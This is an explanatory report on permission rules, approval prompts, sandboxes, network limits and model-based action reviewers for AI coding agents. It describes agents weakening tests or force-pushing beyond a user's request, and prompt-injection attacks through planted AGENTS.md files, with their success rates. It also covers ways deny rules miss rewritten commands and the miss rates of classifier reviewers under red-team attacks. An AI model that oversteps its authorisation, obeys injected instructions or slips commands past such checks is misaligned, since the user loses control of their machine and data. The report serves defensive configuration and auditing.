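# Permission, data-retention and network-isolation controls for AI coding agents

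## What a coding agent can do and where its data goes

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads code, edits files and runs commands in a loop until a task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A developer starts the agent in a project folder and types a request in ordinary English, and the agent then works with roughly the same access to the machine as the developer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* (November 2026 version) says that Claude Code can run any command the developer could run from a terminal, including package managers and system utilities.

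A coding agent's language model usually runs on another company's servers, so the agent has to send it any code it works on. An organisation that adopts an agent therefore has to decide what the agent may do on the machine it runs on and what data may leave that machine. Command and file rules, approvals, sandboxes, network limits, retention terms and private deployment each address part of this decision.

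### A failing test, step by step

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests" in a JavaScript project. The program on the developer's machine first assembles a prompt. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) lists the parts of a Codex prompt: general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may use, a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user's files, the current folder, and finally the developer's sentence. The program sends the whole prompt to the model as a web request.

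The model can only return text and cannot run anything itself, so its reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to read a file, run a command or do something similar. A Codex call to the shell specifies the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Here the command is `npm test`, which runs the project's tests.

Before running a call, the software checks it against its rules, which can be an allow-list of permitted actions or a deny-list of forbidden ones. As of November 2026, Claude Code in its Manual mode reads files inside the project and runs a built-in set of harmless commands, such as `ls`, without asking. For most other commands it shows an approval prompt, which pauses the action until a person or an automated reviewer accepts it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* reproduces the prompt for `npm test`. The developer can accept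 once, accept and stop further questions about `npm test`, accept and switch to auto mode, or refuse. Choosing "don't ask again" saves a permanent rule for that repository.

Many developers will never see that prompt, because interactive terminal sessions in current versions start in auto mode unless someone has changed the setting. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

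Once the call passes, the command runs as an ordinary process on the developer's machine. If the developer has turned on a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network the process can reach. The tests fail and print an error. The software adds that output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which replies with another tool call, perhaps a search for the relevant source file. Reading the file, editing it and rerunning the tests each take another round trip. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call.

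Codex sends the whole history with every request. If each step adds about the same amount of text, *k*, then *n* requests send a total of *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk*, or *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. Twenty requests therefore send about 210 times the text added in one step. If the agent opens a source file early on, Codex sends it again with every later request until the software replaces the history with a shorter summary. Bolin gives a privacy reason for this design. Because each request includes the history, the provider does not need to store it. This suits customers with zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering, with stated exceptions.

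### The model and the harness

A coding agent's harness is the software that surrounds the model, carries out its requests and applies the permission rules. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as "a model plus a harness." It divides the harness into seven parts, and one of them, safety and permissions, varies enormously between agents. Mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines, limits only cost and the number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and operating-system sandboxes for three platforms. The same model can therefore work under tight limits in one product and almost none in another, so assessing the model alone tells an auditor little about either product.

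On a laptop, the harness runs locally and the model runs on the provider's servers. In cloud sessions, the harness runs remotely too. Claude Code on the web copies the repository into a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and Codex cloud works in containers that OpenAI manages. The model can also run outside the provider's servers, because the address to which Codex sends its requests is configurable. That address can be a model gateway, a server between agents and models that handles access, routing and logging, or a machine running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run. Private deployment means running the agent, the model or both inside a network the customer controls.

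### Four routes out

Data can leave through requests to the model, the tool vendor's uploads and telemetry, network traffic from commands, and connected services.

A coding agent sends code to the model's provider even when it runs on a laptop. With Claude Code, for example, only the harness is local. The model cannot read the disk, so the harness must copy text into a request before the model can work on it. In Bolin's example, Codex runs a command that displays a README file, and the next request to the server includes the file's contents. In the failing-test case, the harness sends source files the same way, along with error messages, search results and any other command output, including a password if a test prints one. A file that no tool opens and no command prints stays on the laptop, at least in a local session. Encryption protects the request in transit, but the provider receives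 it in readable form. Zero data retention changes only what happens to the code after the provider receives it.

Claude Code also uploads data separately from the model's work, and Anthropic's *Data usage*, in a copy from May 2026, describes these uploads. By default, it sends usage metrics to Anthropic, without code or file paths, and error logs to Sentry, an error-tracking company. The `/feedback` command sends the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. A satisfaction survey may be followed by a request to share the session transcript. If the user agrees, Claude Code removes keys and tokens that match known patterns before uploading the transcript, but leaves source code unchanged. Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months.

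Claude Code turns off metrics, error logs and feedback reports by default for customers who reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex or Microsoft Foundry. With every provider, it still sends a site's hostname to Anthropic to check against a blocklist before fetching a web page. The setting that turns off all "non-essential" traffic does not turn off this check, which has its own switch.

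Documentation of this kind needs to be checked against actual network traffic. In *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna intercepted the program's connections and found that it sent usage metrics to Datadog, a monitoring company that is not on Anthropic's list. The capture is undated and the destinations may have changed since, but an auditor can repeat the capture.

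The commands a coding agent runs can open their own network connections. Installing a package contacts a registry, a test may call an outside service, and a script can post files to any address. This traffic need not pass through the model, and the harness may have access only to the command that started it. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex gives commands no network access unless the user or an approval grants it. Claude Code isolates commands only after someone turns on its sandbox. Its rules can forbid the download program `curl`, but Anthropic warns that a deny rule matches the command as written, so a Python script that makes the same request would not match. An egress proxy, a relay through which outgoing traffic must pass, avoids this problem by permitting or refusing each destination regardless of which program made the request.

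The last route is through MCP servers, programs that give the agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. For example, a server might search a ticket tracker or query a database. The model writes the request, the harness passes it on, and the server's operator receives whatever the request contains. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic checks the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not security-audit them. A project's `.mcp.json` file is not a full inventory of its servers, because personal settings, plugins and account-level connectors can also add them.

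### Four sources of harm

The most obvious danger is that the agent makes a mistake. Anthropic's threat model for deployments lists model error alongside prompt injection. An agent told to fix a test might weaken the test, or run the suite against a live database because a configuration file pointed there. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can reverse a bad edit, but no such copy exists for a remote database or a deployment. When the harness summarises a long session to save space, it can drop detailed early instructions, such as a developer's warning to leave a folder alone, but a deny rule set in the harness still applies.

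Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because the model receives the developer's request and the material the agent reads in the same stream of text. Labeling the text helps only partly. Codex gives each item a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but standing instructions from files get the same "user" role as the developer's typed request, so an attacker who can plant an instruction file can write instructions that have that role too.

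Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an attack attempted in October 2026 using an instruction file. The company's researchers found the file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, where a website can place a file without a click. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the file was an `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents read automatically, and it looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, register an MCP server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious package. Forever's product stopped the package before installation.

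When the researchers reproduced the attack, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90 percent of attempts. When they gave Claude Code a similar file they had written, it redirected its model connection to their server in about half of attempts, which exposes the user's login token. Forever ran the trials itself and sells protection against such attacks. The Codex attack also works only in a folder the agent already trusts, though Downloads becomes one once someone has worked there. Even so, the rates are far too high to rely on the model to refuse.

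A package is code that other people wrote, and a malicious one can do harm when someone installs or runs it, even if it doesn't trick the model. In *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, Arghire (2026) reported eight such packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, from a campaign that began in August 2023. Developers faced this risk before agents existed, but an agent that installs dependencies on its own creates more opportunities for harm.

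The agent's own software can also carry malicious code. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that the copy stayed up for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 and reached at most 5,000 users by Cursor's count. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent out the machine's details and the names of its environment variables, and tried to open a tunnel for remote login, which failed on most machines for lack of administrator rights. Extensions run with the editor's own permissions, so the agent's command rules and approval prompts did not block the code.

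Vendors collect data in normal operation, without any attack or fault. As of May 2026, Anthropic kept data from consumer accounts for five years if the user allowed training on it and for 30 days otherwise. It kept commercial customers' data for 30 days as standard and did not train on it unless the customer opted in. A provider that holds prompts can run cross-request monitoring, an automated search for misuse that is visible only across many requests. However, a breach, a court order or a change of terms could expose the source code it holds. Even a zero-retention agreement may not cover every model. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, though it now lets some organisations use its Fable model without this retention.

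### What each control covers

No single control covers all four routes and all four harms, and some controls depend on each other. Anthropic points out that a hijacked agent could send out login keys if its sandbox had open network access, and could tamper with the system to regain network access if its sandbox had open file access. Administrators can impose many of the controls through managed settings, which users cannot override. The table applies only if each control works as its maker intends.

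| Control | Routes it limits | Harms it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for commands and files | Commands and MCP calls that match a rule; model requests, where a rule keeps the agent from reading a file | Mistakes and injected actions that the rule's author foresaw | Commands in a form no rule matches; what a permitted program does once it runs; vendor uploads and retention |
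| Approvals | Commands and MCP calls that trigger a review | Mistakes and injected actions that the reviewer recognises | File reads that need no approval; side effects of an accepted command; hidden code in a package; vendor uploads and retention |
| Sandbox | Command traffic; files that commands could otherwise read and pass on | Damage from mistakes, injected commands and packages that run inside it | Model requests; vendor uploads; MCP servers and built-in file tools that run outside it; editor extensions |
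| Network limits | Command traffic; vendor uploads and MCP connections too, if the whole agent sits behind the proxy | Theft of data after an injection or by a malicious package | Data going to a permitted destination, including the model provider; damage on the machine itself |
| Retention terms | None: the data still leaves | Collection by the vendor, within the stated exceptions | Mistakes, injection and malicious packages; data that commands or MCP servers send to others |
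| Private deployment | Model requests, if the model runs inside the customer's network | Collection by the model provider | Mistakes, injection and malicious packages; command traffic and outside MCP servers; telemetry that nobody has switched off |

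## Writing rules for commands and files

A rule determines whether tool calls that match a pattern run, pause for approval or are refused. Most products label these outcomes allow, ask and deny, while Codex uses `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`.

Anthropic points out that a line in an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` affects what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code permits, because the harness enforces these rules. An important restriction, such as "never push to the main branch", therefore needs a rule as well as an instruction.

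### What a rule matches

A Claude Code rule names a tool and, in parentheses, the calls it covers. The Bash tool runs shell commands, so `Bash(npm run lint)` matches only the command `npm run lint`. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(npm run test *)` matches every command that starts with the words `npm run test`.

The words before the first asterisk limit which commands the rule matches. `Bash(git log *)` covers one git subcommand, while `Bash(git *)` covers them all. `Bash(git * main)` also matches any subcommand, along with any option before the subcommand, including one that makes git run another program. Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules with an asterisk in that position.

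Before matching a command against its rules, Claude Code removes certain wrappers, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. In several doubtful cases, deny rules match more broadly than allow rules. If a command starts by setting an environment variable, a deny rule still matches, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of safe ones. If a path runs through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), an allow rule applies only when both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies when either does.

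Codex matches more literally. It turns the command into a list of arguments and compares that list with the pattern from the start, according to a May 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Rules*, which labels the feature experimental. The pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches `gh pr view 7888` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because the `--repo` option comes between `pr` and `view`. A rule can include examples that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file.

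An allow rule also grants more in Codex than in Claude Code. Both skip the approval prompt for a matching command, but Codex then runs the command outside the sandbox. A developer who only wants fewer approval prompts when running tests may not need an allow rule in Codex, because tests can usually run inside the sandbox without one.

Each rule in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has three fields: an action, a resource and an effect. For example, a rule with the action `shell`, the resource `git push *` and the effect `deny` blocks pushes. The October 2026 version of OpenCode's *Permissions* describes wildcard patterns much like those in Claude Code.

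### Which rule decides

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, regardless of how specific each rule is. If a team denies `Bash(aws *)` to keep the agent away from its Amazon cloud account but allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)` so that the agent can list stored files, Claude Code refuses `aws s3 ls` because the deny rule matches first. Similarly, a broad ask rule overrides a narrower allow rule.

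To get the exception, the team has to delete the broad deny rule and leave the other `aws` commands without a matching rule. Claude Code then asks about those commands in Manual mode and refuses them in `dontAsk` mode, which never prompts.

The same order applies across settings files, so a deny rule in either a developer's personal settings or the project's settings blocks a command that the other allows. Mods, which are extensions that can answer permission checks, are an exception. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

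Codex applies the strictest matching command rule, so it would also refuse `aws s3 ls`. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so it runs `aws s3 ls` if the rule allowing it comes after the rule denying `aws *`, and blocks it if the order is reversed.

As of August 2026, Docker documents yet another order for its own agent software, which checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. An ask rule for `git push` therefore has no effect if an allow rule covers every git command. A team that copies its policy from Claude Code could lose that prompt without any error message.

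Products also differ in what they do when no rule matches. In Claude Code, the outcome depends on the permission mode. Codex runs the command in its sandbox. By default, according to OpenAI, it asks before editing files outside the workspace or running a command that needs the network.

According to its documentation, OpenCode asks the user for permission when no rule matches an action. This rarely happens, because every agent starts with a base policy whose first rule allows everything. Under that policy, OpenCode asks only before reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords and keys. It can read and edit files outside the project folder without asking.

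| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a command rule compares | Text, with wildcards | The list of arguments, from the start | Text, with wildcards |
| What "allow" grants | No prompt | No prompt and no sandbox | No prompt |
| When several rules match | Deny, then ask, then allow | The strictest verdict applies | The last match applies |
| When no rule matches | Manual mode asks, except about built-in read-only commands | The command runs in the sandbox, and Codex asks if it needs more access | OpenCode asks, but its default rules match almost everything |

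### Compound commands

A shell accepts several commands on one line. For example, `npm test && npm publish` runs the tests and, if they pass, publishes the package. If the harness checked only the start of the line, a rule allowing `npm test` would also allow `npm publish`, so harnesses split the line and check each command.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sema Code*, give the condition as a formula for their open framework for coding agents. Let a command *c* consist of the parts *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₚ, joined by operators such as `&&` or `;`, and let *W* be the allow-list. Then:

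allow(*c*) ⇔ head(*c*ᵢ) ∈ *W* for every *i* from 1 to *p*

The head of a part is the command it begins with. If any head is missing from the list, Sema Code requests approval for the whole line. Before showing the request, it has a language model check the line for signs of command injection. This check adds a round trip to the model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it won't catch injections the model fails to recognize.

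A deny rule needs only one matching part to block the line. Both conditions follow from ranking the verdicts as allow < ask < deny and giving the line the highest verdict among its parts:

verdict(*c*) = max(verdict(*c*₁), …, verdict(*c*ₚ))

Codex and OpenCode both document this principle. Claude Code follows it too, but also asks before running some combinations of commands that it would run individually without asking. It runs `cd packages/api` and `git status` each without asking, but asks about `cd packages/api && git status` because git can execute hooks (scripts attached to a repository) in the new folder. It also checks redirections separately. Permission to run `git commit` does not cover writing its output to a file, so Claude Code checks that file against its edit rules.

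Matching rules to commands depends on splitting the line correctly. Codex splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats the whole script as a single call to the shell. An allow rule for `git add` then does not apply, which is the cautious result. However, a `forbidden` rule for a program inside the script does not match either, leaving the sandbox to limit any damage. Claude Code checks for deny and ask matches inside loops and nested commands. In Manual mode, it asks about any command it cannot fully parse, unless a deny rule has already blocked it.

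### A policy for one repository

The policy below is for a JavaScript project in Claude Code. It extends Anthropic's published sample settings and deliberately includes the conflicting `aws` rules.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm run lint)",
      "Bash(npm test *)",
      "Bash(aws s3 ls)"
    ],
    "ask": [
      "Bash(git push *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(aws *)",
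      "Bash(curl *)",
      "Read(.env)",
      "Read(secrets/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The verdicts in the table follow from the November 2026 documentation. They apply to a session that starts in the project's main folder, in Manual mode and without a sandbox.

| Request | Claude Code's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs it | The allow rule matches, with or without further arguments |
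| `git status` | Runs it | The command is in the built-in read-only set and needs no rule |
| `npm test && npm publish` | Asks | No rule covers `npm publish` |
| `cd packages/api && git status` | Asks | Git could run hooks in the new folder |
| `git push origin main` | Asks | The ask rule matches |
| `aws s3 ls` | Refuses | The deny rule for `aws *` comes before the allow rule |
| File-reading tool on `config/.env` | Refuses | A bare filename matches at any depth below the current folder |
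| `cat .env` | Refuses | Claude Code recognises `cat` as a file command and applies the `Read` rule |
| `node scripts/report.js`, a script that opens `.env` | Asks | No rule covers the command, and the `Read` rule does not apply to files the script opens |

In the `node` example, the developer sees a prompt to run an ordinary script, which shows the command but not the files the script will open. If the developer accepts, the script can read the passwords in `.env`. If a test opens `.env` during `npm test`, the developer sees no prompt.

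The same `Read` rule causes both `.env` refusals, although `cat` is a shell command. Anthropic's documentation has said since at least May 2026 that a `Read` deny rule stops `cat` and some other commands that Claude Code recognises. *Permissions and sandboxing*, UT Austin's 2026 lecture slides, says that the rule cannot stop `cat`. The slides are still right that the rule does not control what a process does once it is running.

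### Rules for files

Mistakes in file rules are easy to make and hard to notice, because the only symptom may be that the agent reads a file it should not. In Claude Code, an absolute path starts with two slashes, while the meaning of a path with one slash depends on which settings file contains it. `Read(/secrets/**)` in a project's settings refers to the `secrets` folder in the project. The same line in a developer's personal settings refers to `~/.claude/secrets`, so it does not block access to the project's `secrets` folder.

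`Read(.env)` covers the current folder and everything below it, but not a parent folder or another project. `Read(//**/.env)` covers the whole disk.

Claude Code also accepts some rules that have no effect. It does not check searches against `Grep(docs/**)`, so blocking searches of the `docs` folder requires a deny rule for `Read(docs/**)`. A `.claudeignore` file also has no effect. A `Read` deny rule blocks reading and the main editing tools, but not the tool that edits notebooks, so a file that no tool may change also needs an `Edit` deny rule. The `/permissions` command lists every rule and the settings file it comes from, but an auditor still has to work out which paths each pattern covers.

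Claude Code allows limited exceptions to file denials. If a deny list contains `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)`, the agent can read `sample.env` but no other file whose name ends in `.env`. An exception cannot unblock part of a folder that another rule blocks as a whole, or override a rule from a different settings file.

Codex's file rules are more flexible. OpenAI's *Permissions*, a July 2026 page on a feature still in beta, says that a rule for a more specific path overrides a broader one, so a user can deny `~/Documents` and still grant write access to `~/Documents/codex`. If two rules name the same path, the denial takes precedence. For commands, by contrast, a narrow `allow` never overrides a broad `forbidden`.

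The products also differ in what their file rules cover. Claude Code checks `Read` and `Edit` rules itself before it runs a tool, according to a University of Vermont guide. Without a sandbox, those rules don't cover files that a Python or Node script opens. The operating system enforces Codex's file rules on sandboxed commands, so a script that `npm test` starts cannot open a denied file. However, Codex runs commands with an allow rule outside the sandbox, and according to the documentation, file denials are guaranteed only for sandboxed commands. Adding the test runner to Codex's allow-list could therefore remove the protection for `.env`.

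### Why matching text is weak

A rule checks the text of a command, but the harm comes from what the command does. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's `package.json` file names. That script runs the project's tests, which run the project's code and its dependencies. If the agent can edit the tests and `package.json`, as it usually can, allowing `npm test` comes close to allowing it to run any code.

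A wildcard rule for a program whose main job is to start other programs can permit any command. For example, devbox runs commands in a development environment, so `Bash(devbox run *)` permits anything that comes after `run`. Anthropic recommends writing one rule for each full command instead, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code drops broad allow rules known to permit arbitrary code execution, such as unrestricted shell access, wildcard rules for Python or Node, and package managers' `run` commands. Commands matching these rules would otherwise skip the auto-mode classifier. Anthropic says that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

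Deny rules can miss commands because there is usually more than one way to do the same thing. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 deny-lists from GitHub projects. Depending on the type of file operation, 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the lists meant to block it missed at least one command that could perform it. Adding more entries is unlikely to fix this. Anthropic says that a deny rule is not a security boundary around a program.

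Deny rules are still useful against mistakes, because a model that runs a destructive command by accident will probably write it in the usual form, which the rule will match. But a prompt injection can steer the model towards an unusual form, and a malicious package can act without sending any command through the harness. An organisation needs a sandbox for those threats.

A hook can check commands more carefully than a pattern can. In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook is a program that runs before each tool call and can inspect the full command with its own logic. It can block a call that an allow rule covers, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule. Once the command starts, the hook cannot control what it does. Someone also has to write and maintain the hook.

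### What to put in each list

An allow rule saves more prompts when the agent runs the command often, but the risk it adds depends mainly on the worst thing the command can do. If the agent runs a code-style checker forty times a day, allowing it saves forty prompts a day and adds very little risk. Allowing a deployment script that runs once a month saves only one prompt a month, and because the rule stays in force between uses, a mistaken or injected call could trigger a deployment at any time.

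Many developers choose very broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

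The number of entries in an allowlist is a poor measure of risk. A list with only `Bash(python:*)` on it permits far more than a list of forty exact, read-only commands. An auditor should look first for shells, interpreters and programs that start other programs.

The UT Austin slides include the instructor's own settings, which allow every shell command except about twenty disastrous ones. The instructor advises students not to start with these settings and relies on other habits for safety, such as committing and pushing all important work and reviewing every change. These habits help with damage to files but do little about theft, because restoring a backup doesn't undo the leak of a password.

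A very short allow-list produces many prompts, and people who see many prompts stop reading them. The best list has narrow entries but covers the commands that cause most of the interruptions. The slides suggest adding rules one at a time, when a prompt becomes annoying and the developer can explain why it is safe to skip. This also avoids useless entries, such as rules for the read-only commands that Claude Code already runs without asking.

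The allow-list should hold frequent commands with a narrow effect, such as a specific style checker. For its own engineers, OpenAI (2026) allows Codex to run `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which show proposed code changes, and `kubectl get`, `describe` and `logs`, which inspect servers. These commands change nothing, but they can still reveal data, such as stored passwords displayed by `kubectl get`, and their output goes to the model. A team with sensitive systems should check what a read-only command can show before allowing it. A test runner belongs on Claude Code's allow-list only if a sandbox confines the tests or the team accepts that the agent can run any code the project contains.

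The ask list suits legitimate actions that affect other people or are hard to undo, such as pushing code, publishing a package, deploying or changing a live database. In auto mode, where a classifier handles most approvals, a matching ask rule still prompts a person. Ask rules should name specific commands because, by default, Claude Code skips a general ask rule for all of Bash when a command runs inside the sandbox. It still applies a specific rule such as `Bash(git push *)`.

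The deny list should hold actions that the agent never needs, such as reading private keys, using administrator rights or overwriting shared history with a forced push. A deny rule with only a tool's name hides the whole tool from the model, and `mcp__*` hides every tool from MCP servers. Broad deny rules work well as long as nobody needs an exception. Anthropic notes that deny rules apply in every permission mode, including `bypassPermissions`, which skips approval prompts and ignores allow rules.

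## Deciding who approves the remaining actions

Rules cover only the actions that someone foresaw. The remaining decisions can go to the user, to a second model that reads the proposed action, or to a system that examines what a command does. Claude Code and Codex offer review by a second model. Systems that examine a command's effects are still research prototypes.

### What people catch

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of approval prompts, but it gives no sample size or time period. In August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97 percent.

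How many harmful requests people approve is a better measure of carelessness than their overall approval rate. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer approves 97 of them. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests reflexive clicking, and notes that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. But the gap is weak evidence, since people can reject a plan because they dislike the design.

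Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode, Anthropic's model reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

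The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers protecting their own projects may do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the reviewer that won. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes don't easily explain that drop, but it fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them.

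Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers about their habits instead. They recruited users of coding agents in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and the paid survey platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 responses after removing those that were incomplete, duplicate, rushed or suspicious. They asked how often people approved each of seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. Among the individual types, the share was highest for access to the internet and connected services, at 36 percent, and lowest for reading secrets, at 21 percent.

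People who check code carefully do not necessarily check actions carefully. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67 percent did so, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who did not know of one. However, respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, less often approved four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

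These are self-reports about the past month, so poor memory or a wish to look careful may have distorted them. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be reasonable. The survey had no question about allow-lists, which determine the prompts a person still gets. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages don't represent developers in general. They also don't measure how many harmful actions anyone approved.

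A few users may not notice permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners who use AI agents, screened out anyone who had not noticed an agent asking for permission, and 107 of 115 participants continued.

### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026. Auto mode is now the usual starting mode, although organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration for health data still start in Manual mode. It applies the user's rules first, then allows most file reads and edits inside the project. It sends most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, to a classifier.

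Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It removes the agent's explanations so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, so hostile text in a web page may mislead the agent but doesn't reach the classifier directly. These removals also leave out context the classifier may need. For example, if the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

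The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage processes the same material with step-by-step reasoning and often clears the action.

Its instructions divide dangerous actions into two groups. Hard denials, such as sending secrets to an outside address, apply even when the user asks for the action. Soft denials, such as force-pushing over a branch's history, can be overridden by a written exception or an explicit request. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. An organisation can add its own rules in plain English, but a developer's personal exception can override the organisation's soft denials, so a firm limit should be a hard denial or an ordinary deny rule.

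When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If an unattended run has nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on. Claude Code also denies an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict. A user can approve a blocked action afterwards, but Anthropic says the classifier checks the retry too and may block it again.

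Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, has a narrower scope because most commands run inside the sandbox without review. According to a May 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, such as running a command outside it, reaching a blocked network address or editing a file elsewhere on the disk. It also reviews calls to MCP tools that require approval. It does not check actions that the sandbox already permits, such as deleting a source file in the project.

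The reviewer is a separate Codex agent that receives a shortened transcript, including tool outputs, and can make read-only checks. It could therefore find out where the job number came from, but hostile text in a tool's output can also reach it. When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex gives the main agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result another way. Codex ends the main agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can authorise one retry of one exact action with the `/approve` command, but the reviewer can still refuse it.

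*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect on interruptions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask.

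### How often the model reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can block a harmless action (a false alarm) or let a harmful one through (a miss). The table gives the rates that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |
| Auto mode | Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% missed |
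| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Auto-review | Requests from OpenAI's internal use | Not published | 0.9% refused |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that exceed the request | Not published | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Not published | 0.7% missed |

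The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to everyday use, because those were real mistakes by an agent trying to help. It is also one of the least certain, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic measured it with an older classifier model, Sonnet 4.6, and has since made Sonnet 5 the default. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

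OpenAI's 0.9 percent false-alarm rate may include some correct refusals, because Trębacz and colleagues compared Auto-review with the decisions of users who had approved the requests, and some of those users may have clicked without reading. The 0.7 percent miss rate covers only attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Auto-review misses 9.8 percent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers considered many of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

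Outside testers have tried to get attacks past both reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, and the classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference comes from the models. With no reviewer, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models, so there were almost none left for auto mode to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03 percent succeeded. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

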